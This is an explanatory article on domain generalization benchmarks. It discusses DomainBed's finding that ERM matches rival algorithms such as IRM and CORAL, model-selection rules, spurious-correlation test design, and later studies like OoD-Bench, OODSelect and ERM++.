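- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains three models with each combination of hyperparameters, each on two of the training domains, and tests each model on the third. The combination with the best average is then used to train a final model on all three. This rule assumes that the training and test domains are draws from one population of domains.
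- *Oracle selection* picks the model with the highest accuracy on the reserved sketches. It needs data that a real user would not have, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report it only as a diagnostic. To limit the advantage, they evaluate each combination of hyperparameters once, at the end of training, and do not allow a choice among earlier checkpoints (saved states of the network).

Leave-one-domain-out validation gave lower average accuracy than training-domain validation for all fourteen algorithms, even though it seems closest to the real task of generalizing to an unseen domain. ERM's average fell from 66.6% to 63.2%, and Colored MNIST alone accounts for 2.1 of those 3.4 points.

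The rule fails there because only two training domains are available. Suppose the hidden domain is the one where colour matches the label 90% of the time. The other two have match rates of 80% and 10%. A model trained on just one of these learns to use colour, and is then right only 10% or 20% of the time on the other. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so its hyperparameters are selected. That is very probably why ERM's final accuracy in this test was 50.0%. IRM has a further handicap because its penalty works by comparing training domains, and here it has only one. *OoD-Bench* (2021), a later benchmark, dropped the rule partly because it requires so much computation and partly because it removes so much of the training data when there are only two domains.

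Choosing a model without test data remains an unsolved problem. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) examined selection rules that use the differences between training domains, including one developed on complete benchmark results and then applied to new datasets. None of the rules reliably improved results in the target domains. Training-domain validation is still used, for example in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), which follows the DomainBed protocol but leaves out the two MNIST datasets.

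### The average results

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that their ERM outperformed the best competitors, averaging 81.9% against 81.6% on the four datasets with suitable published results. The margin is small, and some of the earlier work used a smaller network, but the comparison gave the competitors an advantage because they chose the best one separately for each dataset.

PACS was the only one of the four datasets where a competitor stayed ahead of ERM. RSC's published accuracy was 87.8%, also with ResNet-50, against 85.5% for ERM. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC under DomainBed's protocol, it scored 85.2%. Differences in implementation and tuning can evidently change accuracy by as much as the gains that papers report for new algorithms.

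For the second finding, they ran all fourteen algorithms on all seven datasets. These are the average accuracies for ERM, IRM and CORAL:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Oracle selection | 68.7% | 66.9% | 69.2% |

With training-domain validation, four algorithms (CORAL, SagNet, Mixup and MLDG) did better than ERM and nine did worse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no algorithm beats ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules, but in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. The same statement was correct in the preprint, where the largest lead was 0.9 points, for MMD.

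Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM in a t-test at the 5% level, given the number of trials they ran. With three repetitions, such a test has little power, so it cannot show that the algorithms are equally good. CORAL's 1.8-point lead looks fragile, because 1.1 points of it come from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, where results varied a great deal between repetitions. Its lead on OfficeHome is more convincing, at between 2.0 and 2.8 points under all three rules, with no standard error above half a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

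### Where IRM lost ground

IRM's average was 1.2 points below ERM's with training-domain validation, but the gap was far from uniform:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 52.0% | +0.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | −0.3 |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | +1.0 |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | −2.0 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 64.3% | −2.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | +1.5 |
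| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% | −7.0 |

DomainNet accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 points by which IRM trails ERM on average. On the other six datasets, IRM trails by an average of about a quarter of a point. IRM's DomainNet result also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard error of 2.8 points against 0.1 for ERM. Group DRO and VREx did about as badly as IRM on DomainNet, and MMD did much worse, at 23.4%.

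The hyperparameter search may partly explain IRM's low accuracy on DomainNet. DomainBed draws IRM's penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so only about three of the 20 draws fall below 1. If DomainNet requires a weak penalty, IRM has only about three attempts at finding a good learning rate, compared with 20 for ERM. Late training may also lower IRM's accuracy. With oracle selection, which considers only the final state of each network, IRM's accuracy on DomainNet was even lower, at 28.0%.

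Colored MNIST was built to show IRM's strength, yet with training-domain validation IRM's average accuracy on it barely differs from ERM's. The average covers three tests, because DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn. Only one of them repeats the original experiment, in which the link between colour and label reverses at test time. In the other two, the reversed domain is part of the training data, so colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples. Colour is then almost useless as a predictor, and ERM gains little from relying on it. Both methods scored between 71% and 74% in these two tests.

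The original test gives a much starker result:

| Selection rule | ERM, reversed domain | IRM, reversed domain |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Oracle selection | 28.7% | 58.5% |

With training-domain validation, IRM fails as completely as ERM. Colour predicts the label about 85% of the time in the two training domains and shape at most 75%, so the model that relies most on colour scores best on the validation examples. Training-domain validation therefore rejects the values of $\lambda$ that make IRM work. Oracle selection keeps them, and IRM's average over the three tests rises to 67.7%, against 57.8% for ERM. The success that Arjovsky and colleagues reported on this task also depended on tuning with the test domain, a practice that *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) calls unrealistic.

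Even this large gain did not put IRM ahead of ERM overall, because IRM was 13.3 points behind on DomainNet with oracle selection. In the preprint by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, IRM was slightly ahead with the same selection rule, at 69.2% against 68.9%, so the order of two methods this close can change between versions of the benchmark.

### Why ERM was hard to beat

In the preprint, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four reasons why ERM did so well against published results: the larger network, data augmentation, careful tuning, and the use of all the digits in Rotated MNIST. For the 2021 version, they tested the first two by training ERM on ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18, each with and without augmentation.

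The larger network raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, and augmentation raised it by 0.5. These averages include the two MNIST datasets, which use neither a ResNet nor augmentation. On the other five datasets, the larger network raised accuracy by about five points, several times CORAL's lead over ERM. Augmentation helped mainly on Terra Incognita, where it added about five points, and slightly reduced accuracy on several other datasets. ImageNet training had already used augmentation, so the pretrained networks may already have gained much of its benefit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in new domains depends mainly on how accurate the network was on ImageNet.

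That explains why ERM compares well with older results, but not why the algorithms in DomainBed tied, since they all had the same backbone. A simpler explanation for the tie is that most of the rivals are ERM plus an extra term, and they behave like ERM when the weight on that term is small enough. A sensible hyperparameter search should therefore find a setting that does about as well as ERM, even if the extra term is useless. Training-domain validation favors a small weight whenever the extra term lowers accuracy on the training domains.

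Poor model selection cannot be the whole explanation, however, because oracle selection removes much of that problem and the best average was still only half a point above ERM's. Oracle selection raised ERM's average by 2.1 points (the paper's text gives 2.3), nearly all from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. More searching might widen the gaps a little. With 100 draws instead of 20 on PACS, ERM gained 1.3 points under oracle selection but nothing under training-domain validation.

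### Limits of the negative result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their claim to their own datasets, networks and search procedure, and they leave readers to judge how relevant that setting is. They argue that a broad claim that some algorithm does not outperform ERM is impossible to prove, because it does not specify an exact experimental setting. They also acknowledge that some competitors might beat ERM with stronger implementations. They published the code so that others could try, and by July 2024 the suite had grown to more than thirty algorithms and eleven datasets, according to Facebook Research's *Welcome to DomainBed* (2020), the project's regularly updated guide.

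The result can depend on the task. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They found only marginal gains over ERM overall, but in diagnosing motor faults the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question their own test sets. They see no obvious reason why a network that has seen only realistic photographs should recognise cartoons, and anyone who needed a cartoon classifier could label some cartoons. Medical images from different hospitals, or driving scenes from different cities, would be more realistic tests. It is also unknown how high accuracy on the existing datasets can go without data from the test domain. ERM may already be close to that limit, or all fourteen algorithms may be about equally far below it.

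## Whether the tie reflects the methods or the test sets

Domain generalization methods may have tied with ERM because they add little. Or they may work as intended but have been tested on datasets where relying on a spurious feature rarely lowers accuracy. There is evidence for both explanations, and both could be true.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* sorts the features that do not determine the label into two groups. Some feature values occur only in training or only at test, such as pencil strokes when all the training images are photographs. They produce *diversity shift*. Others occur in both but change their relation to the label, like colour in Colored MNIST, and produce *correlation shift*. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of these features $z$ in the training and test data, $\mathcal{S}$ the values that occur in only one of them, and $\mathcal{T}$ the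 values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that red and green are equally common, and that colour disagrees with the label in 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images. No new colour appears in the test images, so the diversity shift is zero. For each colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8, so the correlation shift is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 1.6) = 0.8$.

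Because nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, *OoD-Bench* trains a network to tell training examples from test examples and estimates both shifts from the network's learned features. On the red and green digits, it estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and no diversity shift. Tinting the test digits blue without changing the link between colour and label gave a diversity shift of 0.93 and no correlation shift.

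By this measure, diversity shift dominates PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, whereas IRM mainly targets correlation shift. *OoD-Bench* compared ERM with fifteen other algorithms on these three datasets and on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. It then compared them on three datasets dominated by correlation shift: Colored MNIST, a modified version of the CelebA face collection, and NICO, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs. An algorithm gained a point for each dataset where it scored above ERM's margin of error and lost a point for each where it scored below that margin.

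| Algorithm | Diversity shift (4 datasets) | Correlation shift (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| ERM | 0 | 0 |
| CORAL | 0 | −1 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 |

No algorithm had a positive score in both columns, but the scores exaggerate the differences. MMD earned a point on PACS for a lead of 0.2 percentage points, and its average over the four diversity datasets was lower than ERM's. VREx and Group DRO were both within the margin of error of ERM on CelebA and NICO. Their positive scores come entirely from Colored MNIST, where VREx reached 56.3% and ERM 29.9%. IRM had the highest accuracy on Colored MNIST, at 60.2%, but was 1.8 percentage points below ERM on CelebA.

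*OoD-Bench* also used oracle selection for Colored MNIST and CelebA. Its results therefore confirm DomainBed's finding that some methods beat ERM under an extreme correlation shift when tuned on the test domain. They show little sign of a similar advantage on photographs.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a reason for the tie. Its theory favours specialised methods when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as in Colored MNIST, but these conditions may not hold for the subtle, high-dimensional shifts in DomainBed's other datasets. In the paper's own version of Colored MNIST, IRM's lead over ERM also shrank with more data, from 72% versus 69% with 500 training examples to 91% versus 90% with 2,000.

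### When a test set exposes a spurious feature

Across many trained models, accuracy in the test domain often rises roughly linearly with accuracy on the training domains, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Many researchers have taken it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that it reflects a fault in the test sets. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if its shift does not make reliance on spurious features harmful, and they prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the shift makes such reliance harmful.

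Three of the same researchers, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, state the condition simply in a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. The spurious correlation must reverse in the test domain, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

A small example shows why a slight weakening is not enough. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and suppose that in training an invariant feature and a spurious feature each have mean $y$ and variance 1, with independent noise. A model that uses only the invariant feature is 84% accurate, and one that adds the two features together is 92% accurate. The test domain changes only the spurious feature's mean:

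| Spurious mean in the test domain | Invariant feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| $0.7y$ | 84% | 89% |
| $0.41y$ | 84% | 84% |
| $0$ | 84% | 76% |
| $-y$ | 84% | 50% |

In the first row, an algorithm that discards the spurious feature scores five points lower than ERM. IRM could therefore work as intended and still score lower than ERM on such a test set.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they examined. The datasets came from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection built around real-world shifts, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The article also gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that learns to look for the tube would do well on test images with the same pattern but miss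 patients who had not yet been treated.

A dataset that shows accuracy on the line can still be useful. If a correlation still helps in the domains where people will use the model, relying on it is reasonable, and ERM is a sensible choice. Some researchers go further and say that a correlation that holds across the whole test set is not spurious, but an average over the whole test set may hide groups of examples for which the correlation is harmful.

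### Subsets where the line reverses

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such groups with a method called OODSelect. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, starting weights and hyperparameters, and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect gives each test example a weight between 0 and 1. It then uses gradient descent on these weights to minimize the correlation between the models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples, with a penalty that keeps the subset near a chosen size. The researchers measured the final correlation on models not used in the selection.

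On the full test sets, the correlation was 0.89 for Terra Incognita, 0.86 for chest X-rays and 0.81 for PACS. Yet every dataset contained a subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. These are the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
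| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The selected examples are not just the hardest ones, since the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models misclassified most often. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. The reversal weakened but persisted when the selection models and test models came from different architecture families. Some subsets have a recognisable theme. In Terra Incognita, OODSelect tended to pick partly hidden bobcats photographed in infrared and leave out centred bobcats in daylight.

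This is good evidence that averages hide failures, but it is less direct evidence about the tie between ERM and its rivals. OODSelect searches for examples that produce a negative correlation, and the results on held-out models show that the correlation carries over to new models but do not show that it carries over to new images. The experiment also varied architectures and settings but not training objectives, so it does not show that IRM or CORAL would beat ERM on the selected examples. The argument is also weak for PACS because only 6% of the test set shows the reversal.

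### Better training for ERM

If the choice of objective matters little, something else should explain the differences in accuracy. DomainBed found that a larger network improved accuracy several times as much as CORAL did. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) later improved nearly every part of ERM except its objective.

The first change in ERM++ is to the length of training. DomainBed stops after a fixed number of steps, which on many datasets is before validation accuracy has levelled off. ERM++ trains until it levels off, then trains again for the same length on all the data, including the fifth that DomainBed reserves for validation. It also starts from better pretrained weights. The remaining changes keep the network close to those weights. ERM++ trains the new classification layer alone for several hundred steps before adjusting the rest, and it averages the network's weights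 over the course of training.

These accuracies are averages over the five DomainBed datasets that aren't based on MNIST. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2% | 61.1% |
| ERM with CORAL | 64.5% | – |
| ERM with MIRO | 65.9% | 73.7% |
| ERM with MIRO and SWAD | 68.1% | – |
| ERM++ | 68.9% | 78.6% |
| ERM++ with MIRO | 69.4% | – |

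With ResNet-50, ERM++ gained 4.7 points over the ERM baseline in this comparison and 5.6 over DomainBed's own average for the same datasets. CORAL added 0.3 points. MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained network. It added 1.7 points to ordinary ERM but only 0.5 to ERM++, so a gain over a weak baseline can evidently shrink once the baseline improves.

The ViT-B results suggest that a better backbone is not always enough. Ordinary ERM did worse with ViT-B than with ResNet-50, and on Terra Incognita it scored 35.3%, against 67.4% for ERM++. Teterwak and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting and to fine-tuning that destroys useful pretrained features. MIRO's gain of 12.6 points on ViT-B shows that a specialised method can help a great deal, but MIRO works by preserving the features the network learned in pretraining, whereas IRM and CORAL are designed to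 find something that the training domains have in common.

ERM++ changes the pretrained weights as well as the training procedure, so its gains do not come from tuning alone. The new weights also raise the question of what data the network was pretrained on.

### Whether the test domain is still unseen

DomainBed's networks are pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so using the photos in PACS as the hidden domain hardly tests generalization to an unseen kind of image. DomainBed's ERM scored 97.2% on those photos and between 79% and 85% on the other three domains, though photos may simply be easier to classify.

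To address this leakage, Yu and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers either train networks from scratch or use self-supervised pretraining, and that they test on several domains. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, so it cannot leak them, but it may still leak images. Training from scratch prevents both kinds of leakage but moves the benchmark further from how people build image classifiers in practice.

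The problem grows with the pretraining data. Dong and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web, on a dataset of actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon figures. The largest version of CLIP averaged 91.1% without any training on the dataset. ERM, trained on video and sound from the other domains, reached 68.9%. The best specialised method reached 71.0%, and a model trained directly on the test domain reached 92.8%. Cartoons were probably not a new domain for CLIP.

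But on videos of kitchen tasks filmed from the cook's point of view, the same CLIP model scored 33.0% and ERM scored 59.8%. Large-scale pretraining seems to solve domain generalization only where web data already covers the test domain.

### Video, motors and smartphones

The comparison by Dong and colleagues also tests whether DomainBed's finding recurs on other kinds of data. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, using training-domain validation for all nine methods. The specialised methods did better in their results than their overall conclusion of marginal gains suggests. One of these methods, MOOSA, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons that used several training domains, by 1.0 (sentiment analysis) to 8.3 points (motor faults).

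MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one type of input from another and reassembling shuffled pieces, and balances the influence of the different inputs. Its advantage does not come from enforcing invariance between domains. Other methods were less reliable. MBCD, for example, did best on the kitchen videos with picture and sound, 5.1 points above ERM, but came last on the motor data.

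In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They compared thirteen objectives, including ERM, on four network architectures. In one set of tests the hidden domain was a dataset collected by other people with other phones, and in the other it was a new position on the body. No objective significantly beat ERM overall in either set, and several did significantly worse than ERM in the cross-dataset tests.

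ERM++ came closest across datasets, but its lead of 0.8 points was not statistically significant. The networks in this comparison started from random weights, so they had no pretrained knowledge to preserve. That fits the view that much of the gain from ERM++ on images depends on pretraining.

Changing the network itself improved accuracy more. DDG, a module that adapts the network's filters to each input, significantly raised accuracy across datasets by 1.4 points, and combining it with ERM++ raised the gain to 2.9. Across body positions, the best combination gained 4.9 points. These last two figures are somewhat inflated, because Napoli and Borin ranked many combinations by their accuracy in the test domains. Still, luck is unlikely to explain why DDG was part of all ten leading combinations across datasets and nine of the ten across positions.

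Neither study included IRM. They extend DomainBed's result to new data and newer methods, but they provide no new evidence about IRM itself.

### Recent claims to beat ERM

Papers continue to report gains from new methods on DomainBed's datasets. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) trains networks on synthetic examples that blend several domains. On OfficeHome, every method it tested except Domain MixUp, an older blending method, beat ERM by more than the variation between random seeds. But Domain MixUp had the largest gain on DomainNet, at 1.06 points. Comparing gains with the variation between seeds is a more lenient test than DomainBed's, which includes the variation from the hyperparameter search.

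Many papers do not rerun the baseline. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, takes ERM's 85.5% on PACS from DomainBed. The comparison is fair only if the new method used the same backbone, data splits and tuning budget, and did not benefit from improvements in training since DomainBed.

How much this can matter is clear from *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), which sets published results on Terra Incognita beside its own reruns:

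| Method | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.1% | 49.0% |
| IB-ERM | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| IB-ERM's lead | 10.3 points | 1.3 points |

IB-ERM adds a penalty that limits how much information the features carry. On OfficeHome, where the same paper reran both methods, it scored 1.5 points below ERM. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) runs unmodified DomainBed ERM alongside its own method and keeps test-domain data out of checkpoint selection. A claimed gain of a few points is hard to interpret without such controls.
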